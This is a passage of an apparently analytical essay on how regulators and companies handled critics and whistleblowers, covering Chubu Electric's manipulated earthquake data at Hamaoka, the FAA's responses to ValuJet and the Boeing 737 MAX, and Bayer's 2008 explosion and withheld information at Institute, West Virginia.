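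Real waves are more complicated than those in this example, and the staff were looking for waves that fitted an existing design limit, not necessarily the weakest ones available. Chubu said in March that it had not been able to confirm how the selection had affected the results. But the example shows why the NRA could not detect the trick by checking the 20 waves it was given, because the representative wave really was the closest to their average.

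The NRA's strictness seems to have led Chubu to use the worse method. In May 2018 it told Chubu to include a nearby fault called A-17 and to assume that earthquakes could begin closer to the surface. Chubu raised the top of the earthquake zone from a depth of 8 kilometres to 5, so it had to redo its calculations. Method 1 no longer produced a suitable wave, and staff turned to Method 2. The NRA was right to demand harsher assumptions, but it did not check whether the company ran the new calculations honestly.

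The cheating may have started before the NRA existed. nuclear-news' *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026), a repost of a Kyodo news agency story, cites one unnamed source for the claim that the cheating may have begun after an earthquake in August 2009 shook reactor 5 beyond its design limits. If that is correct, the tougher rules that followed Fukushima can't have been the original cause.

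### Alerts inside the company

Reports that Chubu ignored internal warnings from 2018 onwards are largely correct, and the best evidence is the company's own account. In August 2018 someone in its nuclear civil engineering department objected that the documents for the NRA did not explain how staff chose the representative waves. Others later raised doubts about Method 2 or said the documents should describe what staff really did. Despite the repeated objections, nobody corrected the documents.

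The outside panel that Chubu appointed in January 2026 found that the problem extended to senior managers, who dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). "Ignored" is therefore slightly too mild a word for some of the alerts, which managers considered and rejected.

Chubu had the safeguards that companies usually promise after a scandal, including a helpline for employees and technical checks by experts from outside the department. In *Reading the Investigation Report on the Improper Conduct at Hamaoka*, a blog post about the panel's findings, Wakasugi (2026) notes that neither worked. One reason, according to Chubu's summary, was that whoever approved a document for the NRA did not have to confirm that its authors had dealt with the experts' comments.

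Managers had also made it harder for employees to be honest. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that they had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the review for taking so long. The panel did not link the president or chairman directly to the manipulation. But employees can work out what their managers want without an order, and a colleague who objected was asking them to accept more delay.

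### The tip of 2025

In February 2025 the NRA received a tip through the legal reporting system for nuclear whistleblowers. It normally publishes its dealings with power companies, but it kept these private to protect the informant and investigate carefully, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. The NRA, like NISA, withheld information, but it had a much better reason than NISA had for its two-year delay. The reactors were also idle, so waiting a few months put few people at risk.

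The NRA, like its predecessor, began by asking the accused company for an explanation. After the first meeting with the NRA, in May 2025, Chubu's staff told the company's president that they could answer the questions on technical grounds, and did not mention suspected misconduct. Three more meetings followed. In October the NRA asked to see the original reports from the contractor that had run the simulations. By 1 December staff had told the compliance department that those reports showed both methods, and on 18 December the company told the NRA.

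The NRA questioned Chubu before demanding the contractor's reports, which gave the company time to tamper with the evidence. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2026 that, according to NRA staff, Chubu had gathered and rewritten data after the questioning began, affecting 69 of the 225 sets. "We suspect there was a cover-up," said the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka. Demanding the reports earlier might have prevented some of this, but a sudden request for exactly the right documents might also have helped Chubu identify the informant.

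The NRA suspended its review in late December 2025, according to Gulf News' *Japanese nuclear plant faces scrutiny over potentially underestimated earthquake risks*, and announced on 7 January 2026 that it was scrapping the review. The public announcement came about 11 months after the tip, compared with almost 26 months in Sugaoka's case, and there is no report that the NRA revealed the informant's name. The separate regulator treated this warning better than the ministry had treated Sugaoka's.

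The NRA had done much less well at finding the problem on its own. Chubu's staff were already using Method 1 when the company first applied, and the NRA reviewed the application for more than a decade before the tip led it to discover this. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that the outside panel found improper practice, such as false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments under suspicion. Independence gives a regulator more reason to look for problems, but it doesn't give the regulator the contractor's files.

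A modest spot check would probably have been enough. Even before the panel reported, Chubu could identify at least 108 of the 225 cases as Method 1 or Method 2 from the contractor's reports. If an NRA inspector had read the reports for five cases chosen at random, the chance of missing all of those 108 would have been

(117/225) × (116/224) × (115/223) × (114/222) × (113/221) ≈ 3.6%,

so the inspector would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the inspector would have recognised what the reports showed, which is easier with hindsight, and that the company would not have changed them in advance. In both 2002 and 2025 a contractor held information that the operator had not volunteered, which is a good reason for a regulator to go to contractors early.

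### Who paid, and what comes next

On 14 September 2026 Chubu announced that its president, Kingo Hayashi, and chairman, Satoru Katsuno, would resign, and that it would withdraw the restart applications. Okada (2026), in *Behind Chubu Electric's Misconduct, a Fixation on Restarting Reactors*, notes that the panel's report avoided words such as "fabrication" and "falsification" and instead described staff as "artificially" selecting waves. TEPCO had similarly avoided the word "meltdown", but the panel did describe in detail what the staff had done, so readers could judge it for themselves.

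Chubu submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister on 26 November. The plan contains 36 measures, and an outside committee will check whether the company carries them out, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Business Improvement Plan to Industry Minister* (2026) from Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a little-known news site. The company also disciplined seven former executives. Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that it asked Katsuno, president when the misconduct occurred, to voluntarily return half of six months' pay, and is making a former head of the nuclear civil engineering department return half of two years' salary. Hayashi was not punished because nobody had confirmed that he was directly involved.

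These penalties are heavier than the resignations alone and some of the penalties that followed the TEPCO scandal, when the departing chairman and president received advisory posts at the company. Chubu also expected a special loss of 380 billion yen (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). A loss of that size should make other utilities more careful if they think they will be caught.

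It is less certain that anyone will. Two days before Chubu submitted its plan, opposition MP Kotaro Tatsumi asked the NRA to run its own analyses to check the companies' figures. The NRA declined, according to *NRA Should Run Its Own Analysis* (2026) in Shimbun Akahata, the newspaper of Tatsumi's Communist Party. Repeating every calculation would take considerable resources, but the NRA could repeat a sample. Chubu still intends to apply again to restart both reactors.

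## What happened when aviation officials answered critics by vouching for safety?

American aviation officials vouched for the safety of the airline ValuJet in May 1996 and grounded it five weeks later. They vouched for the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and grounded it the next day. In both cases the FAA already had documents that should have made it more cautious. But some of the critics were worried about something other than the hazard that killed people, which makes it harder to judge who was right.

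### ValuJet before the crash

ValuJet began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 51 by February 1996. It kept fares low partly by paying contractors to do its heavy maintenance. The FAA's Atlanta office, which oversaw the airline, asked for more inspectors, but regional managers refused because a staffing model suggested the office might already have too many. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the model did not account for how fast an airline was growing.

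The headquarters report of 14 February 1996 only suggested considering recertification for ValuJet, though people often describe it as a call to ground the airline. The report's evidence was fairly strong. ValuJet had broken regulations 46 times since 1993, and 20 of those cases were still open. In two years, FAA inspectors had checked the airline's manuals and procedures only six times and had not checked its structural inspection programme at all.

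The manager responsible for the report said he had personally handed a copy to the deputy director of flight standards, who testified that he knew nothing of it before the crash. The Atlanta office never received the report, though someone at headquarters passed on its main concerns. By then the office had its own worries, and on 22 February it began a special 120-day inspection of ValuJet. A week later, inspectors told the airline that its culture might be "in conflict with operating to the highest possible degree of safety".

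By 1 May they had carried out 306 inspections and recorded 131 findings. Five of the six aircraft they examined straight after routine maintenance had faults, although the most notable were problems such as loose hardware and defects in flight attendants' seats. In the first week, ValuJet postponed repairs to an average of 58 items a day, up from 12 in January. Some of that increase may be because staff report more faults when inspectors are watching.

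The table sets what FAA staff were finding beside what the public or Congress heard.

| Date in 1996 | Inside the FAA | Outside the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| February | Headquarters staff suggest considering recertification, and Atlanta halts ValuJet's growth | Neither the FAA nor ValuJet discloses the restriction |
| April | The special inspection continues | ValuJet's president calls its safety record "certifiably among the very best" in the industry |
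| 2–6 May | Staff finish an analysis of low-cost airlines' accidents and a draft report on the special inspection | Both documents stay internal |
| 11–14 May | Officials review what they know after the crash | Transportation Secretary Federico Peña and FAA head David Hinson say ValuJet is safe |
| 7–11 June | A draft questions ValuJet's maintenance but notes improvements | Hinson again tells a senior congressman that ValuJet is safe |
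| 17 June | Hinson accepts his inspectors' advice to ground the airline | The FAA announces the grounding |

The analysis of 2 May is the most awkward document for the officials. Its authors wrote that ValuJet "dominates the accident data", according to Government Executive's *In Wake of ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (1996). Mary Schiavo, the transportation department's inspector general, told Congress that officials went on television and cited the same analysis as evidence that all airlines were equally safe. (She added that another airline in it had a rate roughly four times ValuJet's.)

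### Five weeks of assurance

Hinson and Peña flew to Miami after the crash and vouched for ValuJet on 12 May. Senator William Cohen later read one official assurance from those weeks to the House Subcommittee on Aviation: "The airline is safe; otherwise, we wouldn't allow it to fly." This argument is circular, because critics were asking whether the FAA should have been allowing ValuJet to fly.

Hinson gave a more thoughtful defence in June. He said the FAA had what he called a logic problem. It considers an airline safe if the airline complies with the regulations, and it assumes compliance until inspectors find otherwise. The FAA had grounded five airlines the year before, and Hinson said that, if asked, he would have called any of them safe a week or a month before its grounding. This was candid, but it means passengers would have heard the same assurance about an airline the FAA was about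 to ground.

On 15 May Hinson ordered a 30-day investigation. About 60 inspectors carried out some 2,000 inspections. On 12 June officials were still drafting an agreement that would have let ValuJet keep flying 36 aircraft. Then the inspectors in Atlanta began to see a pattern in faults they had treated as isolated. Anthony Broderick, the FAA's senior safety official, agreed under questioning that no new events had changed their minds. They had drawn a new conclusion from much the same facts, and at least 13 of the 34 incidents in the grounding order had happened before the crash. Hinson pointed out, though, that four years' worth of inspections in four weeks would turn up problems at any airline.

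Congressman Bud Shuster suspected that politics had influenced the grounding, because Hinson had briefed White House staff that day. Hinson and three other officials testified that he had made the decision that morning and that nobody at the White House had tried to change it. Broderick retired within two weeks. ValuJet paid the FAA $2 million, reorganised its maintenance and resumed flights on 30 September with a much smaller fleet.

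None of the documents about ValuJet's record mentioned the hazard that caused the crash. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor in Miami, had removed old oxygen generators from other ValuJet aircraft. These canisters make oxygen for passengers through a chemical reaction and become very hot. SabreTech's staff packed them without safety caps in cardboard boxes and sent them back to ValuJet as cargo marked "empty". At least one went off in the hold of Flight 592.

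Before the crash, none of the FAA's three big inspections of ValuJet covered its heavy-maintenance contractors. The FAA's maintenance inspector for the airline began inspecting SabreTech, one of those contractors, in January 1996 but left after about three hours to deal with another problem. The NTSB concluded that proper surveillance of SabreTech might have exposed its deficiencies. The people who thought the FAA was supervising ValuJet poorly were therefore right, but they had not predicted a fire. If the FAA had grounded ValuJet in February, Flight 592 would not have taken off, but another airline could have loaded the same kind of cargo.

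The NTSB itself gave the warning that came closest to the actual hazard. In February 1988 a DC-9 landed at Nashville with a fire in its cargo hold, which the pilots could learn of only from the cabin crew, who told them the floor was hot and soft. The board asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in such holds, but the FAA did not. The holds were supposed to starve a fire of air, which could not work when the cargo produced its own oxygen. After the ValuJet crash the board named the FAA's refusal as one of three probable causes. According to a letter from the NTSB, the board also found that a smoke alarm would have given the pilots more time to land, and that they would most likely have stayed on the ground if the fire began before take-off.

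The FAA accepted more than 80% of the NTSB's recommendations, but that percentage is a poor measure of how much danger remains, because some of the recommendations it did not accept may be expensive measures against serious hazards. In 1998 the FAA finally required airlines to fit fire detectors and extinguishers in cargo holds that lacked them.

### The inspector general goes public

In *I Don't Like To Fly*, Schiavo (1996) told Newsweek's readers that she had avoided ValuJet "because of its many mishaps". The article was dated 20 May, but the Los Angeles Times had already quoted it on 14 May in *Start-Up Airlines Experience Rough Air on Safety Issue*. Most usefully, she wrote that many FAA inspectors simply examined whatever aircraft were there when they were on duty, so they inspected one plane 200 times in a year and others never.

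Inspectors general usually report to the head of their department and to Congress, not to the public. Senator Ted Stevens accused Schiavo of "destroying confidence" in air safety and began a review of whether her audits supported her claims. The FAA quickly issued a rebuttal, according to Aviation Week's *Schiavo Targets FAA Inspectors*. At the June hearing, Congressman William Lipinski complained about officials who made "headline-grabbing pronouncements" without first trying the proper channels.

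Lipinski's complaint is weak in this case because Schiavo's office had already tried official channels. Her staff's audit of ValuJet helped prompt the February report, which then disappeared between two offices at FAA headquarters. Stevens's review was more reasonable, since checking a critic's evidence is a way of answering the criticism. Schiavo had also given readers little evidence about ValuJet itself, and she admitted to Congress that she was not a safety expert. The Washington Post thought her candour deserved a serious response.

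Schiavo resigned that summer. She said nobody had forced her out, but industry insiders believed otherwise, according to Aviation Week's *SCHIAVO IS GONE*. This is too little evidence to conclude that she was forced out in retaliation.

### Could better oversight have prevented it?

William Langewiesche, a writer and professional pilot, doubted that any of this addressed the underlying problem. In *The Lessons of ValuJet 592* (1998), he distinguished accidents caused by one obvious mistake or one failed part from "system accidents", in which small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw. He took the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that such accidents are inevitable when an organisation has many parts that affect each other unpredictably and events move too fast for anyone to step in.

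Langewiesche's best evidence comes from SabreTech's hangar. ValuJet's work card required mechanics to fit a cap on any generator that was not "expended", meaning fired. Most of the generators were "expired", meaning too old to use, but had not been fired, and there were no caps. Mechanics put green "repairable" tags on most of them. A shipping clerk mistakenly took the tags to mean the generators were empty, and a ValuJet ramp agent accepted boxes that the airline had no authority to carry. Each mistake was ordinary, and 72 people had worked on replacing the generators, so it is hard to single out one person to blame.

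Langewiesche concluded that more rules can make such accidents more likely, because they add paperwork that people sign without reading. Two mechanics had signed for safety caps that did not exist. He also noted that the generators were safety equipment, and that ValuJet was replacing them because regulations limited their useful life.

Langewiesche's argument explains why an inspector might never have predicted this chain of errors, but a regulator can break such a chain without predicting it. He himself says that caps would have prevented the fire. A detector and extinguisher would have helped against many kinds of cargo fire, whatever mistakes had put the cargo on board. The NTSB had asked for them years earlier, so the accident is only partly an example of the limits of oversight.

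He had a stronger case about the FAA's dual mandate, dating from 1958, to promote aviation as well as regulate its safety. After the crash, Peña asked Congress to remove the duty to promote aviation. Shuster called this a red herring because the law already put safety first. Schiavo wanted the change but called it "a simple word fix" that would achieve little unless the agency's culture changed too. Congress removed the promotion language from the law in October 1996, as Lunken explains in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* The relevant section of *104th Congress Public Law 264* is titled "Elimination of dual mandate". Langewiesche dismissed the change as "a particularly hollow form of political theater" because airlines and their regulator need each other regardless of the law.

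### The 737 MAX between two crashes

The 737 MAX tested his view, because by 2018 it had been 22 years since the FAA lost its duty to promote aviation. The agency still relied on Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of these employees said they had experienced undue pressure.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

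On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure that would stop the nose from being forced down. The order did not mention MCAS, which most pilots had never heard of because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Later that month, representatives of American Airlines' pilots confronted Boeing executives in a meeting that one of the pilots recorded. The pilots were angry that the Lion Air crew had not known MCAS existed, and pressed for a quick fix. The executives replied that Boeing had not wanted to overload pilots with information. Some pilots had also complained about the aircraft and its manuals through a confidential reporting system.

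In an internal analysis that December, FAA staff estimated that without a software fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. This widely reported figure is correct, but only for a fleet left unfixed for decades, and Boeing was already working on a fix. The FAA treated its reminder to pilots as enough protection in the meantime.

A rough calculation shows why that might have seemed reasonable. Boeing had orders for about 4,800 of the aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, the fleet would fly for 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would mean about one in every 9,600 aircraft-years. Around 300 aircraft were flying during the four and a half months after the Lion Air crash, which comes to about 110 aircraft-years. The chance of another crash in that time was therefore

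110 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 1.1%.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after MCAS again responded to a faulty sensor reading, killing 157 people. The crash was a good reason to think that the FAA's estimate of the risk was much too low, although it could also have been very bad luck. If the true risk was ten times the estimate, the chance of a second crash in that period would have been about 11%. Pilots and passengers could not make this argument at the time because the analysis became public only at a House hearing in December 2019.

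Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory near Seattle, had given a different warning before either crash. In June 2018 he told the head of the 737 programme that tired employees were making mistakes as they rushed to build more aircraft, and that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane. He recommended pausing production, but Boeing kept the line running. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board.

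Boeing replied that no investigation had linked factory conditions to the crashes. This was mostly true. Ethiopian investigators later blamed electrical faults that dated from the aircraft's production, but American and French investigators disagreed. Pierson had warned about assembly quality, but MCAS would have been dangerous even in a perfectly assembled aircraft.

### Who grounded it first

After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union's regulator grounded it on 12 March. Boeing said it had full confidence in the aircraft. That evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on the morning of 13 March, and the United States followed that afternoon.

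Elwell said the FAA had waited for data. Improved satellite tracking had shown that the two flights followed similar paths, and investigators had found supporting evidence in the wreckage. Most other countries had acted without this information. They evidently thought that two crashes of a new aircraft in five months justified grounding it until someone could show that it was safe, whereas the FAA wanted evidence that it was dangerous. But the FAA already had such evidence in its own December estimate, which most of those countries probably did not have.

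The House Transportation Committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. The committee's Democratic staff blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing had also known since 2017 that a warning light meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, but did not tell the FAA or airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

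Boeing answered that it had learned hard lessons, cooperated with the committee and changed how it designed and reviewed aircraft. It did not seriously dispute the main facts. In January 2020, a separate committee appointed by the transportation secretary had been milder; it thought the FAA's certification system was basically sound and should be improved rather than replaced.

### After the 737 MAX returned

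The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors. The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, and protects manufacturers' employees from retaliation for reporting problems.

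The law dealt mainly with design, but the next failure happened in the factory. On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX over Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Pierson's old factory had removed the plug for a repair, and the four bolts that should have held it were missing when the aircraft left. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers adequately, and found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed. The missing bolts were just the kind of mistake Pierson had worried about, though they don't show that he was right about the two earlier crashes.

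The FAA acted much faster this time. It grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug the next day, and later that month it stopped Boeing from raising MAX production above 38 a month. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's employees still had reason to doubt they could raise concerns without retaliation.

More employees then came forward. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate committee in April 2024 that gaps in the joints of the 787's fuselage could shorten its life, and that managers had threatened and transferred him for saying so. Boeing rejected the technical claim and said that testing the aircraft far beyond its expected life had found no fatigue. Salehpour's account of retaliation could be accurate even if the aircraft is sound. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's 787 assembly plant, died by suicide in March 2024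 while giving evidence in his own retaliation case.

The criminal case ended without a trial of the company. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA about MCAS, and prosecutors promised to drop the charge if the company complied with the agreement for three years. After the door plug failure, prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024. The Justice Department then made a new agreement that required no guilty plea, and in November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the case at the department's request. He wrote that he did not think the dismissal served the public interest but he had no power to refuse it. The only person prosecutors charged, former Boeing technical pilot Mark Forkner, was acquitted in 2022.

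The FAA began to relax its controls at about the same time. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that declare individual aircraft fit to fly, which it had stopped Boeing from doing for the MAX in 2019. In October it raised the limit on MAX production to 42 a month. These decisions may be justified if Boeing's factories have improved, but they again make safety depend more on the company's own inspectors.

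### What the accident rate can excuse

Flying became much safer over this period. At the 1996 hearing, the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, said the fatal accident rate had fallen by almost 75% since 1967, although Hinson acknowledged that it had improved little in the previous five to ten years. Schiavo cited a Boeing projection that if the rate stayed the same while traffic grew, the world would lose an airliner every eight days by 2013. The rate fell again, so this did not happen.

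In *Airline safety*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–22, compared with one per 7.9 million in 2008–17 and one per 350,000 in 1968–77. The 2018–22 period includes both MAX crashes.

Several members of Congress pointed out in 1996 that driving is far more dangerous than flying, which supports officials who say that flying is safe in general. Alarm that puts travellers back on the roads can kill people too, so an official who wants to calm the public after a crash has a public-safety reason as well as a selfish one.

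But the overall accident rate is a very poor guide to the safety of one airline or one type of aircraft. If an airline with 1% of all flights were ten times as dangerous as the others, it would raise the overall rate by only 9%, which is too little to notice when accidents are rare. The general trend was still improving when the MAX had two fatal crashes in its first million flights, a worse record than the one fatal accident per 1.82 million departures that Hinson had quoted for American airlines in 1996.

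The improvement in safety is also a poor argument against listening to critics, because it came partly from changes they asked for. Airliners now have smoke detectors in their cargo holds because the NTSB repeatedly asked for them and 110 people died. It is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from such warnings and how much from better engines, navigation and training.

From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. Then an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67. NTSB investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had this data while the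 accident record still looked excellent.

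## Did the chemical industry listen to its critics after Bhopal?

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released between 25 and 45 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid that evaporates quickly into a poisonous cloud heavier than air. The gas killed about 4,000 people and injured tens of thousands. The plant's owner, the American company Union Carbide, also made and stored MIC at Institute, West Virginia, next to a historically Black college. People in Institute asked whether the same thing could happen to them, and why the plant needed to keep so much MIC.

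Some companies dealt with the second question almost at once. DuPont and others redesigned their processes to use up MIC as soon as they made it, so the largest possible leak was the amount in a short length of pipe, according to *Testimony of John S. Bresland* (Bresland, 2009). Bresland then chaired the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but can't order companies to do anything. By 2008 Institute was the only American site that still made MIC and stored more than 10,000 pounds of it. Its history therefore shows how long a company could hold out against its critics, but it wasn't typical of the industry.

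### What the neighbours won

Residents and college staff formed People Concerned About MIC. Pam Nixon, a local activist who later became the state's environmental advocate, described the group's work at a congressional hearing in April 2009, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2012). The group invited company officials to explain leaks, worked with doctors on health surveys, and joined the national discussions that led to new disclosure laws.

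On 11 August 1985, eight months after Bhopal, the Institute plant leaked a solvent and aldicarb oxime, an ingredient of the pesticide aldicarb. By Nixon's count, the leak sent 135 people to emergency rooms, including Nixon herself. It did not involve MIC, so an assurance that the plant handled its MIC safely, even if true, would not have helped them.

In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which made plants disclose their releases and give local planning committees the information they needed to prepare for an accident. But the committees got no power to review a plant's safety programme or help investigate its accidents, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). New Jersey imposed stricter accident-prevention rules that same year, and in 1999 Contra Costa County in California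 gave its health department the power to audit and inspect refineries and chemical plants. Many people in West Virginia's Kanawha Valley, where Institute lies, campaigned for similar powers without success.

Plant officials also met their neighbours through a community council. The usefulness of such meetings depends on what the company is willing to tell residents, and how soon. In December 2007 a chemical escaped from the Institute plant, and local officials complained that they couldn't find out what it was. Two months later, plant officials told the council that it was thiodicarb, an insecticide.

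Union Carbide sold the plant in 1986 to the French company Rhône-Poulenc, which became part of Aventis, and the German company Bayer took the plant over in 2002. Bresland told the hearing that a new owner may bring a different approach to safety and to the community. The county's emergency director said that residents had to build trust again with each new owner.

The MIC stayed at the plant throughout, although Union Carbide, Rhône-Poulenc and Bayer all studied alternatives. In 1994 local groups published a report on reducing the stockpile. They said that the plant stored three times as much MIC as had escaped at Bhopal, and that the worst possible release could kill people up to nine miles away. They also pointed to DuPont's process, and to an Israeli firm that made the same product without using MIC at all. The critics had therefore proposed a workable alternative, which companies often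 say critics fail to do.

Rhône-Poulenc did improve the protection around one of its tanks that year. Union Carbide, the previous owner, had hung a steel mesh called a blast blanket around the tank in 1982, two years before Bhopal, and Rhône-Poulenc added a second section above it. Both owners evidently thought a nearby explosion was possible, but they responded by shielding the tank, although their critics wanted it removed.

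### The explosion of 2008

The tank stood beside a unit that used MIC to make methomyl, an insecticide. The process left a waste liquid that still contained methomyl, and a steel vessel called the residue treater heated this waste until the methomyl broke down. The breakdown itself gives off heat. With too much methomyl, that heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, until the vessel bursts. Bayer's written procedures warned of an explosion if methomyl made up more than 0.5% of the vessel's contents.

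Automatic controls called interlocks were supposed to prevent this by blocking the waste until the vessel was ready for it. But the vessel's heater was too small and always left the contents about 10°C too cool for the interlocks to let the unit start. Operators therefore switched off three interlocks and let the methomyl's own heat make up the difference. Bresland said that Bayer's managers and engineers had known about this for a long time. William Buckner, the chief executive of Bayer CropScience's American business, told the hearing that he hadn't.

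On 28 August 2008, staff were restarting the unit after a long shutdown, using a new computer control system with too little training. The written procedures still described the old system. Many of the operators had been working long hours for months, and the one technical adviser assigned to the unit had gone home after a ten-hour day. Operators pumped waste into the vessel before filling it with clean solvent and heating it. Methomyl may have reached 20% of the contents, forty times the limit.

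The pressure rose, and control room staff asked two men, Barry Withrow and Bill Oxley, to find out why. At about 10:35 p.m. the vessel exploded as they approached. Withrow died at the scene, and Oxley died in hospital 41 days later. Six volunteer firefighters and two railway contractors reported symptoms of chemical exposure, though doctors diagnosed heat exhaustion in at least two of the eight.

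People inside the company had already identified some of what went wrong. In October 2007 Bayer had made correcting the unit's procedures a priority, but it had not finished the work. About 25 safety tasks from a 2004 review were also still open. After an explosion in the same unit killed at least one worker in 1993, investigators had told the plant to tighten its rules on bypassing interlocks, but fifteen years later operators were still bypassing interlocks during start-ups.

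### How close was it to another Bhopal?

The MIC tank stood about 80 feet south-west of the residue treater (the Chemical Safety Board's final report says 70). It could hold 37,000 pounds and contained 13,800 that night. The treater, which weighed more than two tons, flew about 50 feet north-east through the unit, away from the tank, and demolished nearly everything in its way.

Staff of the House committee wrote that if the vessel had hit the tank, the consequences "could have eclipsed" Bhopal, as The Charleston Gazette's *Congressional report* (2009) recounts. This was probably an exaggeration. The tank held about 7 tons of MIC, which is between 15% and 28% of what escaped at Bhopal. Even a full tank would have held less than the lowest estimate for Bhopal. The number of deaths also depends on the wind, how many people are nearby and whether they are indoors, so a smaller release could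 in principle do more harm, but nobody at the hearing gave a reason to expect it. (The plant's main stockpile was far larger, but it was underground and in another part of the site.)

It is also possible to estimate roughly how lucky Institute was. Bresland thought the direction of the vessel's flight was a matter of chance. The vessel and the tank were each about 8 feet wide, so they would have collided if the centre of the vessel had passed within 8 feet of the centre of the tank. At a distance of 80 feet, the share of horizontal directions that lead to a collision is

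2 × arcsin(8/80) ÷ 360° ≈ 3%.

This assumes that the vessel would have flown far enough and that nothing would have stopped it. It also leaves out flying debris, some of which weighed up to 100 pounds. EHS Today's *CSB* (2011) reports that the final investigation concluded that if the vessel had taken a different path, pieces of it could have struck pipes at the top of the tank and possibly caused a leak. That finding is more cautious than the committee staff's and probably more accurate.

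The unit had suffered two serious explosions in fifteen years. If explosions continued at that rate, and each had a 3% chance of making a vessel hit the tank, this would happen about once every 250 years. Few people would choose to live beside a plant with that risk of a disaster that could kill hundreds or thousands. Residents were right that the tank was in a bad place, even if their allies in Congress overstated what was in it.

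### What the emergency crews heard

Four minutes after the explosion, the guard at the plant's main gate told the county's emergency call centre that he couldn't give any information. Three minutes later he requested an ambulance for a burned worker, but still couldn't explain what had happened. When a dispatcher asked whether the explosion was in the unit that made Larvin, another insecticide, he answered, "I'm only allowed to tell you that we have an emergency in the plant."

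Fire crews across the river could see a dark cloud moving towards the town of Nitro. The call centre received one substantial message about fifteen minutes into the response. The local volunteer fire chief, who also worked for Bayer, passed on word from the company's incident commander that no dangerous chemicals had escaped. Bresland called this clearly incorrect, because methomyl is toxic and can release other poisons when it breaks down. Joseph Crawford, the police chief of nearby St. Albans, testified that nearly two hours later a commander at the scene radioed that he still didn't know which chemicals were involved.

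At 11:42 p.m., more than an hour after the explosion, the county's emergency director gave up waiting and advised about 40,000 people to stay indoors with their windows closed, which works best if people do it early. According to Bresland, Bayer recommended the same thing a few minutes later.

The plant manager, Nick Crosby, told the hearing that the guard had been overwhelmed and failed to pass on what he knew. This may be partly true, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that managers had told the guard to say only what the incident commander directed. A single source of information can help. At Three Mile Island it brought some order once Harold Denton began to speak for everyone. At Institute, the company restricted who could speak, but the person with the information didn't share enough of it.

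Buckner also assured the committee there had been "no indication that MIC was released". Monitors in and near the unit that could detect MIC were not working that night. The two monitors working at the edge of the site were not designed to detect MIC, and they were more than 800 feet away and not downwind of the smoke. The lack of any indication was therefore no evidence either way. The board thought that some MIC might have escaped from broken pipes, and that at least some of it would have burned or reacted with water from the fire hoses.

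Bayer did some things well. Its fire brigade contained the fire with help from local crews, and the blast blanket seems to have worked. Kent Carper, president of the county commission, harshly criticized the company over that night but gave it "an A-plus" for its earlier work with the county on emergency planning. The failure is harder to excuse because Bayer knew whom to call and had promised to provide better information after the leak of December 2007.

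The company apologised and repeated its promise after the explosion. Then, in late October 2008, county emergency staff learned from journalists of an incident involving methyl isocyanate (MIC) at the plant about a month earlier.

### Two thousand pages of security secrets

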